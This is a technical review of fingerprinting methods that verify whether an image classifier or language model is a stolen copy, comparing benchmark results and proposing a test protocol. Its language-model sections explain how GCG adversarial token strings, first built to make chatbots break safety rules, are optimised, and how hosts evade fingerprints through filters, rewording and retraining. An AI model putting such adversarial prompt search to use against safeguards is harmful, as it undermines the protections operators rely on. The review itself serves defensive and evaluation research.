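Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP and six other methods on 120 copies and 120 independent models per task. They made 20 copies with each of six changes: pruning, fine-tuning, distillation, adversarial training, fine-tuning after adding random noise to the weights, and fine-tuning after pruning. The independent image networks had ten different architectures, including ResNet-18, which the protected model also used. None of the test models had been used to build AnaFP's fingerprint.

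These AUCs are averages over five runs. GMFIP trains a network to generate its queries, while AKH, by Godinot and colleagues, uses natural images that the protected model misclassifies.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | PROTEINS (graphs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.887 | – |
| Universal perturbations | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 | – |
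| GMFIP | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.892 | – |
| AKH | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.636 |
| MarginFinger | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.653 | – |

The PROTEINS dataset represents each protein as a graph, and the task is to classify whole graphs. Four of the methods do not work on graphs because they need inputs with a fixed layout. AnaFP's AUC ranged from 0.736 to 0.971, depending on how the copy was altered. This suggests that inputs near the decision boundary can work on graphs if the owner uses reference networks to choose their distance from it. AKH came second, well ahead of IPGuard, perhaps because it does not have to alter a graph.

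The results for each change on CIFAR-10 are more informative than the overall scores. They include a seventh change, pruning followed by distillation:

| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Noise, then fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Distillation | Pruning, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.756 | 0.689 |
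| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.742 | 0.660 | 0.633 |
| Universal perturbations | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.591 | 0.601 |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.616 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.672 | 0.554 | 0.543 |

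Every method recognised the pruned copies almost perfectly, so these results don't show which method is better. Yang and colleagues did not retrain the copies after pruning, so the remaining weights were identical to the protected model's. Pruned copies were harder to recognise on CIFAR-100, where the AUCs ranged from 0.737 for MarginFinger to 0.963 for AnaFP.

Distillation lowered every method's score, and AnaFP, at 0.756, still made many errors. At the threshold for which Yang and colleagues report error rates, AnaFP caught 80% of the distilled copies but also flagged 22% of the 120 independent models, or about 26. IPGuard caught 58% of the copies and wrongly flagged 46% of the independent models. On CIFAR-100, no method had an AUC above 0.60 for distilled copies.

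A fingerprint's success on an altered copy seems to depend more on what the copy inherits from the protected model than on whether the owner prepared for that kind of alteration. AnaFP's reference pool contained distilled copies but no adversarially trained ones, yet AnaFP did far better on adversarially trained copies, which had started from the protected model's weights, than on distilled ones.

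The mix of copies therefore strongly affects the overall score. Each type of change produced one sixth of the copies, so the overall AUC should be close to the average of the six separate AUCs. Without the distilled copies, AnaFP's average would be about 0.99. If half of the copies were distilled, it would be about 0.87.

### Why these scores are lower than the original ones

On CIFAR-10, IPGuard separated copies from independent models perfectly in the original test by Cao and colleagues, equivalent to an AUC of 1.0. In Yang and colleagues' test, its AUC was 0.715. The original test was easier because it included no distilled or adversarially trained copies and some of its independent models were very weak.

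That cannot be the whole explanation, because IPGuard scored only 0.741 on fine-tuned copies, which it had originally recognised without error. "Fine-tuning" can mean very different amounts of training. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on the protected model's own training data. Yang and colleagues trained their copies for 200 passes through the data, long enough to move the boundary a good deal.

Jiang, Fang and Gong also found, in *IPCert* (2023), that fine-tuning can erase an IPGuard fingerprint. Gong had co-written the IPGuard paper. The researchers trained a protected model on half of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned a copy on the other half for 50 passes. The copy matched the protected model on 3% of the fingerprint inputs, no more than the closest of 50 independent models. In the test by Cao and colleagues, copies fine-tuned on the original CIFAR-100 data had matched on at least 99%.

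The new data may account for much of this difference, but the fingerprints also differed. Jiang and colleagues started their inputs from random noise and chose the class pairs at random, a combination that Cao and colleagues had found less effective.

The ranking of fingerprinting methods can also change with the protected model. Geng and colleagues, from the same research group as Yang, ran a similar test for IrisFP, again with 120 copies and 120 independent models. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the universal-perturbation method scored 0.732 and IPGuard scored 0.675. With a MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, IPGuard scored 0.821 and the universal-perturbation method scored 0.749.

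Test results differed most for adversarially trained copies. ADV-TRA, which follows chains of images across several boundaries, had an AUC of 0.742 on such CIFAR-10 copies in Yang and colleagues' test, but 0.025 in the IrisFP test. The second result is far worse than guessing. Independent models outscored copies in about 97% of pairs, so an owner who relied on this fingerprint would accuse the wrong companies. This is probably because the copies had learned to give altered images their correct labels, while the independent networks, without such training, still made some of the expected mistakes.

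The universal-perturbation method's perfect AUC on CIFAR-10 in its original paper also came from an easier test. The encoder had already been trained using the same extraction attack, and no independent network shared the protected model's architecture.

In each of these comparisons, the researchers included a method of their own, which ranked first in nearly every column. They know how to tune that method and may spend less effort on the others.

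### Queries, representation and detection

To find the source of such differences, Godinot and colleagues split every fingerprinting method into three parts. The *queries* are the inputs the owner sends. The *representation* is the form in which the owner records the answers. *Detection* is the rule that turns two sets of recorded answers into a verdict.

Queries can be random natural images, adversarial examples, images that the protected model misclassifies, or many variations of one image. The simplest representation of a model is the list of its answers to the queries. Another records how much its answers to two related images differ, and a third compares its answers to every pair of images. To detect a copy, the owner either measures the distance between the representations of the protected and suspect models or trains a classifier on them.

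IPGuard queries the suspect model with adversarial examples and measures how often its labels match the protected model's. SAC, which Guan, Liang and He introduced in 2022, can use misclassified images as queries. It builds a table of how similar a model's answers are for each pair of images, then compares the suspect's table with the protected model's. Two models could give different probabilities and still have similar tables if both give similar answers to the same pairs of images.

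The split lets researchers change one part at a time. Godinot and colleagues rebuilt four methods and recombined their parts into about 100 new ones, many of which did worse than the originals. One useful change was to start IPGuard's search from images the protected model already misclassified. With the rest of the method unchanged, this raised the share of copies caught at a 5% false positive rate by about ten percentage points.

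### Asking only about the protected model's mistakes

The simplest method in the study, the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), is named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike but unhappy ones differ. Similarly, good classifiers give the same correct answers but make different mistakes. The owner collects natural images that the protected model gets wrong, sends them to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the same wrong answer.

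An exact copy always matches. For any other model, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often it will differ. Let α be the protected model's accuracy, α′ the suspect's accuracy, and δ the share of all images on which the two disagree. On the protected model's mistakes, they disagree at a rate of at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Suppose both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 12% of images. The bound is then (0.12 − 0.10)/0.10 = 0.2. Out of 1,000 images, the models disagree on 120, and each model gets 100 wrong. When the protected model is right, they can disagree only if the suspect is wrong, which happens at most 100 times. At least 20 disagreements must therefore fall on the protected model's 100 mistakes, which gives the bound of 0.2.

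In this example, the true minimum is higher. If the suspect's 100 errors all fell on images that the protected model gets right, the suspect would be right on all of the protected model's mistakes, and the two models would disagree on 200 images, not 120. Since the models are equally accurate, the number of images that only the suspect gets wrong equals the number that only the protected model gets wrong. Each number can be at most 60, so at least 60 disagreements fall on the protected model's mistakes, a rate of 0.6.

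The same two models would disagree on only 12% of random images. In this example, a query is therefore at least five times as likely to reveal a difference if it uses an image that the protected model misclassifies. But only exact copies are guaranteed to match, so the owner still needs experiments to learn how altered copies respond.

Godinot and colleagues ran those experiments on two existing benchmarks. ModelReuse contains classifiers of dog breeds and flowers, and SACBench contains CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 100 queries and a false positive rate of at most 5%, the methods caught these shares of the copies:

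| Type of copy | Random images | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Zest | AKH | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored less precisely | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transferred to other data | 48% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned | 71% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Extracted from probabilities | 46% | 64% | 59% | 74% | 78% | 81% |
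| Extracted from labels | 7% | 12% | 14% | 38% | 46% | 59% |
| Adversarial extraction from labels | 6% | 2% | 16% | 29% | 92% | 100% |

Copies that kept the protected model's weights were mostly easy to recognise, even with random photographs. Extracted copies were much harder to recognise, especially when the thief saw only labels. A probability of 0.55 for "cat" shows that a picture lies near the decision boundary, while the label "cat" shows only which side it is on. A network trained on labels alone can therefore place its boundary more freely, and IPGuard caught only 12% of these copies.

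AKH caught 46%. Its queries are natural images that the protected model misclassifies, so they also depend on where the model's decision boundary runs. But they resemble the images a thief would use for extraction. If the protected model labels certain cats as dogs, the thief's network learns the same mistake from the labels it receives.

### How easy are the benchmarks?

AKH's strong results partly reflect the choice of test models. Godinot and colleagues measured how often each suspect model disagreed with the protected model on inputs the protected model misclassified. In SACBench, these rates clearly differed between copies and independent models, which suits any method based on mistakes, including SAC, whose developers created the benchmark. In ModelReuse, the rates for the two groups overlapped widely.

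Only SACBench includes fine-tuned copies, transferred copies and adversarial extraction, so AKH's 92% in the last row of the table comes entirely from the easier benchmark. Neither benchmark includes a service that filters its inputs or adds noise to its outputs, although Godinot and colleagues describe both as ways to hide a theft.

Most methods stopped improving after about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench, and SAC and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400 queries. Godinot and colleagues suggest that comparing many answers within one model makes every model, copied or not, look more self-consistent.

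Yang and colleagues later found that AKH scored well below AnaFP on CIFAR-10, at 0.723 against 0.957. The benchmark study appeared before AnaFP, so the two studies don't conflict. AnaFP also uses more information, because it chooses its inputs with the help of twelve reference networks. Making its fingerprint for a ResNet-18 took 33 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for AKH. The studies roughly agree that AKH does better than IPGuard, which it beat in three of Yang and colleagues' four tasks, though by very little on CIFAR-10.

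The results for extracted copies are harder to reconcile. If AKH detects 78% of copies while flagging 5% of independent models, its AUC must be at least 0.78 × 0.95, or about 0.74. Yet Yang and colleagues measured 0.616 for distilled CIFAR-10 copies, which also learned from probabilities. The test models may have been harder, and the queries may also have differed. Yang and colleagues describe AKH as using misclassified training images, whereas Godinot and colleagues suggest the test set as a source. A network trained for 600 passes probably misclassifies few of its training images. Those few may be blurred or wrongly labelled pictures on which many networks give the same answer, which would make them poor queries.

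### Weight changes that target the fingerprint

Fine-tuning and pruning alter a fingerprint only as a side effect. Jiang and colleagues tested the worst case, in which an insider has leaked the fingerprint and the thief alters the weights specifically to defeat it. They searched for a small change to the weights that would lower the matching rate while keeping the network accurate on ordinary images, and measured the size of the change as the distance between the old and new weights.

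On CIFAR-10, moving a network's weights by a distance of 2 lowered the matching rate of its IPGuard fingerprint almost to zero and left the network about as accurate as before. Fine-tuning had moved the weights by 16.67, more than eight times as far, yet the copy still matched on 65% of the inputs. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Most directions barely affect the decision boundary at the fingerprint's 100 points, but a thief who knows those points can find the few directions that affect it substantially.

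The same study measured how two ordinary changes affected the matching rate:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Distilled copy | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Highest of 50 independent models | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Distillation seems to do surprisingly little harm to the fingerprint. It moved the weights by about 15 to 16, slightly less than fine-tuning did, so the distilled copies probably started from the protected model's weights. A student that starts from random weights, as in model extraction, is a harder test. Reports on distillation should therefore state which weights the student started from.

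The worst-case test also defeated a trigger-set watermark, so the weakness is not unique to fingerprints. The watermark survived ordinary fine-tuning better on CIFAR-100, where the copy still matched 36% of the triggers.

An owner can limit the danger by keeping the fingerprint secret, but every query reveals part of it to the service under test. It would therefore make sense to prepare several fingerprints with different inputs and use each only once.

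### A certificate for small changes

Jiang and colleagues designed IPCert to handle the worst case. The tester makes 10,000 versions of the suspect model, each with different random noise added to its weights, and labels each fingerprint input by a vote among them. A small, carefully aimed change to the weights has little effect on the vote, because the noise already moves the weights in every direction.

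For each input, let p₁ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy version of the protected model gives the winning label, and p₂ an upper limit for any other label. The vote cannot change as long as the thief moves the weights by less than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The *certified matching rate* for a change of length R is the share of fingerprint inputs that have the right winning label and an r greater than R. It holds for every change of that length.

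The distances are very small for fingerprinting. Jiang and colleagues used σ = 0.01 in their main fingerprint tests. If p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, the distance r is 0.005 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.023. Even if all 10,000 noisy versions agree, their confidence limits cap r at about 0.031 on a ten-class task. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights more than 500 times as far. A larger σ would increase r, but too much noise damages a network not trained with it.

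The watermark did better because the owner could add noise during training, which allowed a σ of 1. On CIFAR-10, every trigger kept its label for any change up to a length of 1.25. A fingerprint cannot use this technique, because fingerprinting leaves the protected model unchanged.

IPCert also requires the suspect's weights, because the tester must add noise to them. An owner who can only send queries cannot use it on a suspect, though a court-appointed expert could. The worst-case search is probably more useful to the owner than the certificate, because it shows how much depends on secrecy.

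### Copies that do a different job

A thief may want to adapt a stolen network to a new task rather than use it for its original one. In *UniReFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied copies adapted from one vision task to another. The tasks were classification, object detection, which draws a box around each object, and segmentation, which gives every pixel a class. The early layers that the thief keeps are called the *backbone*.

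UniReFP reduces each output to the set of classes it contains so that different kinds of output can be compared. If a detector finds two cats and a sofa, the result is "cat, sofa", which leaves out where the objects are and how many there are.

The method then checks whether the suspect model gives consistent results within groups of images, instead of comparing its answers with the protected model's. The fingerprint has ten groups, each with ten different pictures that carry small perturbations. If the protected model is not a classifier, the owner first adds a classification layer to its backbone. Gradient descent then adjusts the perturbations so that this classifier assigns the same classes to all ten pictures in a group and produces similar internal features for them, while a few independent classifiers assign different classes.

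Suppose a suspect detector examines three pictures from one group and returns "cat, sofa", "cat, sofa" and "cat". UniReFP gives each class in a result an equal share, which produces (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). It then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The identical pair scores 1 and the other two pairs score 0.69 each, for an average of 0.79. An independent detector that returned "cat", "lorry" and "bird" would score 0. The owner averages the scores of all the groups and compares this average with a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments.

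Geng and colleagues tested UniReFP in 18 cases, covering three sets of photographs and six ordered pairs of tasks, with 50 copies and 50 independent models for each pair. The AUC was above 0.8 in every case and at least 0.97 in 13. They also combined an older fingerprint for classifiers with UniReFP's way of reading the answers. On classifiers that had become detectors or segmenters, this combination had an AUC between 0.770 and 0.945, lower than UniReFP's in every case.

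Recognition became harder when the researchers combined the move to a new task with other changes, particularly when they removed 70% of the backbone's weights before attaching the new layers. The AUC was 0.735 for a segmentation model that they pruned, turned into a classifier, pruned again and fine-tuned. A classifier turned into a segmentation model was easier to recognise, with an AUC of at least 0.95 under every combination of changes.

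These copies all kept the protected model's backbone. When Geng and colleagues distilled a copy for the original task instead, UniReFP's AUC for classifiers was between 0.445 and 0.559, which is close to guessing. For segmentation it ranged from 0.260 on one dataset to 0.998 on another. The method is therefore mainly a test for reused weights and is unreliable for detecting extraction. Geng and colleagues also tested AnaFP and AKH on distilled classifiers of pet photographs, where their AUCs were 0.727 and 0.454.

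UniReFP needs both tasks to use the same list of classes. Geng and colleagues do not expect it to work if a thief turns a network that recognises animals into one that recognises vehicles, because the two tasks share no classes.

### A test protocol

These studies suggest a minimum set of conditions for testing a fingerprint:

| Condition | Versions to include |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Full precision and less precise weights |
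| Pruning | With and without retraining, in steps, until accuracy drops by three points |
| Fine-tuning | On the original data and on new data, at several learning rates |
| Extraction | From probabilities and from labels, with random starting weights, in the same and other architectures |
| Adversarial training | Applied to a finished copy, and used throughout extraction |
| Input and output changes | JPEG compression, fewer colour shades, top label only |
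| Replaced output layer | Each task for which a thief might want the backbone |
| Combined changes | Pruning followed by distillation or fine-tuning |
| Worst case | The smallest weight change that defeats the fingerprint |

The tester should measure the accuracy of every copy, because evading the fingerprint counts against the method only if the copy still does its job. Detecting a badly damaged copy is only a minor success. For fine-tuned copies, the distance between the old and new weights shows how strong the change was, so others can tell whether two experiments are comparable.

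The final test needs its own pool of models, separate from those used to build the fingerprint and set the threshold. It should include at least one type of change that was missing from the pool used to build the fingerprint. The independent models should include the difficult cases, which are networks that share the protected model's architecture and training data, or its public backbone. The test should also cover several protected models, since IPGuard's AUC rose by almost 0.15 when the architecture changed.

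The AnaFP and IrisFP tests used 20 copies per change, which is enough to reveal large differences in detection rate but not small ones. If a method catches 16 of 20 copies, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

AKH should be one of the baselines, because it takes seconds and any more elaborate method ought to beat it. Random natural images are another useful baseline. If they catch nearly all the copies made by some change, those copies are too easy to detect to show the value of a new method. Every method should get the same number of queries and the same information from the suspect, and methods that use a reference pool should share one. Each baseline should start from the settings that worked best in its original paper.

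An evaluation should report results separately for each change, giving the AUC and the share of copies caught at a 5% false positive rate. An owner who may go to court will also want the share caught at 1%, which requires a few hundred independent models to estimate. The evaluation should also report the number of queries, the computing time, including time spent on the reference pool, and the variation between runs. Publishing each model's score, accuracy and origin would let readers set their own threshold and recalculate the results for the mix of copies they expect to encounter.

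## Fingerprinting language models with adversarial prompts

An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, but a language model generates text, so the owner first has to decide what counts as the same answer. The model generates one token at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 have vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, respectively.

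*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of the first token as classification. The prompt is the input, each token is a class, and the decision boundary separates prompts that lead to different first tokens. A longer answer depends on several such choices. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, it writes the whole answer about 65% of the time.

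An adversarial prompt pushes the model across these boundaries to an answer the owner has chosen. It usually combines an ordinary question with a string of tokens the owner has optimised on the protected model.

### Searching for a string of tokens

Tokens, like the words and links in graph data, cannot be changed by small amounts. Most methods therefore use *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), a search that Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to make chatbots break their safety rules. It starts with an arbitrary string and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the chosen answer. It then uses the gradient of the loss to find tokens that might lower it at each position. The gradient is only a rough guide because swapping a token is a large change, so the search runs the model on many candidate swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

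Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6. If three candidate swaps give losses of 4.8, 4.4 and 3.9, the search picks the third, which doubles the probability to 2%. Hundreds of such steps can make the answer almost certain. The finished string usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation.

### TRAP: recognising one exact model

Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify it. When Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) tried this in *TRAP*, OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was OpenAI's GPT-4, probably because its training data included other models' answers. A *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a service places before the user's message, was enough to make GPT-4 Turbo answer that it was Claude.

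TRAP instead asks the model for a random number. The owner chooses a number such as 314 and searches for a 20-token string that makes the protected model return it. Another model should return a different number, and would match a four-digit target by chance once in 10,000 tries. Early strings often revealed the target, for instance by spelling out part of it in French, so Gubri and colleagues banned digits and 445 words associated with numbers. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this cut the rate at which other models returned the target from 3.8% to 0.1%.

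The experiment used 100 strings for each of three open chat models, with ten answers sampled per string. When the target number had four digits, the protected models gave it 95% to 100% of the time. The false alarm rate was at most 0.2% per answer across nine other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. With five-digit targets, the success rate for two of the three protected models fell to about 76%.

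TRAP can distinguish closely related models, such as the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This is useful to an owner looking for an unaltered model, but the original study did not test fine-tuned copies. Hu and colleagues later tested such copies, with Llama-3-8B as the protected model. TRAP flagged 60% of the fine-tuned copies and 50% of the independent models, which is little better than guessing.

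Part of the gap between 0.2% and 50% may arise because Gubri and colleagues count single answers, while Hu and colleagues count models, which an owner tests with many prompts. If 0.7% of answers match by accident and one match is enough for an accusation, a test with 100 prompts would flag about half of all independent models.

### ProFLingo: wrong answers that derivatives share

*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts designed to also work on models fine-tuned from the protected one. Like conferrable examples, these prompts should transfer to copies but not to independent models, though the search uses only the protected model. The owner takes a common-sense question, such as where the sun rises, and searches for a 32-token prefix that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "north".

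A prefix that hinted at the answer would mislead any model, so ProFLingo builds prefixes only from tokens that are parts of words and bans the answer's keyword. It also optimises each prefix under two chat templates at once, because a service wraps the user's message in a template that the owner cannot see.

Jin and colleagues made 50 prompts for each of two protected models and tested each set on eight derivatives and eight unrelated models:

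| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rates of derivatives | 0.18–0.58 | 0.14–0.32 |
| Matching rates of unrelated models | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.04 |

The two groups did not overlap, so the AUC was 1.0. With ordinary GCG strings, one unrelated model had reached 0.16, so restricting the tokens evidently helped. Changing the template had little effect, as Llama-2-7B still matched on 92% to 98% of the prompts under six templates.

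Fine-tuning weakened the fingerprint more. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further with an aggressive learning rate, the matching rate fell from 0.96 to 0.62 after only 800 examples. It then declined more slowly, and its lowest value over 240,000 examples was 0.24, still well above that of any unrelated model.

Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored highest in the Mistral test, matching on 70% of the prompts, although according to Jin and colleagues it was not fine-tuned from v0.1. They attribute the high score to similar training and argue that only the owner could produce such a model. That may be true of models trained on a company's private data, but other companies can train on the same public data.

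### Making the strings survive fine-tuning

Both 2024 methods optimise a string on the protected model alone, so the string may depend on details that fine-tuning changes. *SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimised strings jointly on Llama 2 and a pruned version of it, under two chat templates. This raised the matching rate from 14% to 56% on Vicuna, a fine-tuned chat model, and from 8% to 60% on a Chinese version. The 14% and 8% are for strings optimised on Llama 2 alone, which is roughly equivalent to TRAP. The jointly optimised strings reached only 12% on CodeLlama, which had over 500 billion tokens of further training, according to Jin and colleagues.

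Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) also optimise over several fine-tuned versions in *RAFP*, first called RoFL, but choose the answer differently. They start from a very unlikely string of tokens, record the protected model's answer, and then adjust the string to make that answer more likely. They reason that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles common text, not how it responds to such rare strings.

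They support this with a bound on how far one step of fine-tuning can change the logarithm of the answer's probability:

change ≤ ηL² (ρ + (1 − ρ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/n))

Here η is the step size, L is the maximum gradient length, ρ is the share of training prompts that are rare, and n is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, up to a term that is tiny for small steps. If ρ is 0.001, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the bracketed term is 0.028, so the step has at most about 3% of the effect it would have if every example pulled directly against the fingerprint.

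The bound is weaker support than it looks. It covers one step, while fine-tuning takes many. The proof also assumes most of what needed proving, which is that ordinary examples raise the rare answer's probability about as often as they lower it, so that their average effect is close to zero.

The experiments are more persuasive. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned four protected models on five datasets each, and 93% to 100% of RAFP's fingerprints survived, compared with 23% to 63% for ordinary GCG strings. Results were weaker on nine Llama 2 derivatives published by other people, where RAFP's matching rate ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 60%, against 44% for ProFLingo's prompts. None of five unrelated models matched any of RAFP's ten fingerprints, while two of them matched one of ProFLingo's.

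### A near-boundary fingerprint for the first token

Hu and colleagues return to the idea behind IPGuard. Their method, LLMPrint, picks two tokens and searches for a string that makes the protected model slightly prefer one of them as the first token of its answer. With z₊ and z₋ as the logits of the two tokens and m = z₊ − z₋ as the margin, the loss is

−ln σ(m) + α|m| + β max(0, ln Σ eᶻ − z₊)

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the sum runs over the logits of all other tokens. The first term rewards a lead for the preferred token, and the α term keeps that lead small. The β term stops the other tokens from drowning out the pair.

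The weight α serves the same purpose as IPGuard's k. Setting the derivative of the first two terms to zero gives a best margin of ln((1 − α)/α) when α is below 0.5. With α = 0.4, the margin is 0.41, which makes the preferred token 1.5 times as likely as the other.

A fingerprint has about 300 such prompts, each giving one bit. If the service reports token probabilities, the owner can read the preference directly, and the 20 highest probabilities are almost as good as the full list. Otherwise the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts which token comes first more often. That takes 30,000 queries, compared with 50 prompts for ProFLingo. The threshold comes from the average and spread of known independent models' scores.

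Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five protected models and 693 variants that were fine-tuned or *quantised* (stored with less precise weights). Using text alone, it caught 81% to 98% of the copies and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the independent models. The copies it missed tended to have lost much of their general ability. The original IPGuard, transferred to language models, caught none.

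As in the FIT-Print tests, the independent models were all variants of the other protected models, so they came from only a few families. The published scoring rule also has a flaw, because it counts a tie in favour of the preferred token. A service that began every answer with "Sure" would never produce either token first and would appear to share every preference, so an owner should discard ties.

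### Multiple-choice answers

The newest method, from *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), uses multiple-choice questions and asks for a single letter from A to D instead of free text. For each question, the owner picks an answer to which the protected model gives a very low probability, then uses GCG to find a prefix that makes the model choose it.

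Their method, TCF, measures the strength of this reversal in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an answer with probability p. If the prefix raises the target's probability from 0.03 to 0.92, its log-odds go from −3.48 to 2.44. The margin is the smaller of the two distances from zero, here 2.44. If a copy's log-odds with the prefix were 2 lower, it would still choose the target 61% of the time.

Larger margins protect against such losses, but Wu and colleagues found that the strongest prefixes also began to work on independent models. TCF therefore stops the search once the margin reaches a set minimum.

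They compared TCF with three earlier methods on 19 to 25 models for each protected model, using 20 questions per fingerprint. One of the three, ZeroPrint, comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) and does not search for a chosen answer. It rewords prompts slightly and measures how the suspect's answers change. The AUCs were:

| Protected model | TCF | ZeroPrint | ProFLingo | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
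| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.923 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.789 | 0.824 | 0.759 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.825 | 0.600 |

The scores behind these AUCs are closer together than the table suggests. Llama-3-8B, the protected model, gave the target answer on only 65% of the questions. Its derivatives averaged 45% and independent models 29%, or about nine and six questions out of 20. With only four possible answers, an independent model can often match by chance, so an owner would want many more questions before accusing anyone.

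Wu and colleagues also tested a commercial service, OpenRouter, which hosts other companies' models. The protected Llama model gave the target answer on 29% of the questions, and three unrelated models did so on 0% to 12%. The protected model scored above all the others, but it was the only one to detect, and 29% is close to what picking letters at random would give. TRAP did better here, with 45% matches for the protected model and none for the others, as expected when the hosted model is unaltered.

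### Temperature and hidden instructions

A service also controls the *sampling temperature*, which sets how randomly the model chooses tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. TRAP's prompts still produced their target at least 81% of the time at temperatures below 1. RAFP's matching rate stayed near 100% up to 0.7, and TCF's AUC stayed above 0.91 at every temperature Wu and colleagues tried. A thief could raise the temperature further, but this would damage the service. At a temperature of 2, Llama-2-7B-chat failed to return a valid four-digit number 35% of the time.

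Hidden system prompts are a bigger obstacle for strings that the owner optimised under only one system prompt. Gubri and colleagues tested TRAP under eight alternatives, and it did fairly well under some and poorly under others. RAFP, which optimises over several templates, kept 70% to 100% of its matches when the template changed. Wang and colleagues found that using several templates also helped against fine-tuning, even when they optimised on Llama 2 alone, with the matching rate on Vicuna rising from 14% to 34%.

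When Jin and colleagues tested two models trained to reason step by step, they had to add an instruction to answer directly. LLMPrint might fail completely on a service that hides the reasoning, because the first token the owner sees would not be the first one the model produced.

### Filters that recognise the strings

Strings of nonsense are easy to detect by their *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives each one 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. A service can refuse any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen limit.

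Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*. Several of these schemes are watermarks, because the owner trains the response into the model. Filtering out unnatural prompts defeated every fingerprint query from RoFL and ProFLingo, with little loss of quality for ordinary users. Earlier work had mostly tested fingerprints against routine changes such as fine-tuning, not against a host trying to avoid detection. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise lists fingerprint removal among the problems researchers have neglected.

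Tsai and colleagues confirmed the weakness in their own method. They set a filter to reject the most surprising 5% of ordinary prompts, and it rejected all of their original fingerprints. Adding a penalty for perplexity to the search cut rejections to 20%, but the matching rate on fine-tuned copies fell from 100% to 80%. A stronger penalty cut rejections to 10% and the matching rate to 60%.

Other designs hide the string better. Wang and colleagues split it among the cells of a table, where odd fragments are less surprising. Wu and colleagues scatter it through the question, which gave the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared and kept the AUC high. Of LLMPrint's prompts, 81% passed a perplexity filter and 95% passed a detector built to catch malicious prompts, which left enough for the test to work.

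The service can also alter a prompt instead of refusing it. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that randomly deleting 5% or 10% of the characters is especially damaging to ProFLingo, whose prefixes depend on exact tokens. Wu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt with another language model weakened every method they tested, though it weakened TCF less than the others.

A thief who learns the prompts can also train the model to stop responding to them. Wu and colleagues leaked half of a fingerprint to a simulated thief, who eventually erased every leaked response. The other half largely survived, and when the strings were scattered over eight places in each question, the copy still gave at least 80% of the unleaked target answers.

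### Copies made by training on a model's answers

The evidence is weakest for extracted copies. Tsai and colleagues list distillation among the changes that could erase their fingerprints, and Hu and colleagues count only fine-tuned and quantised models as copies.

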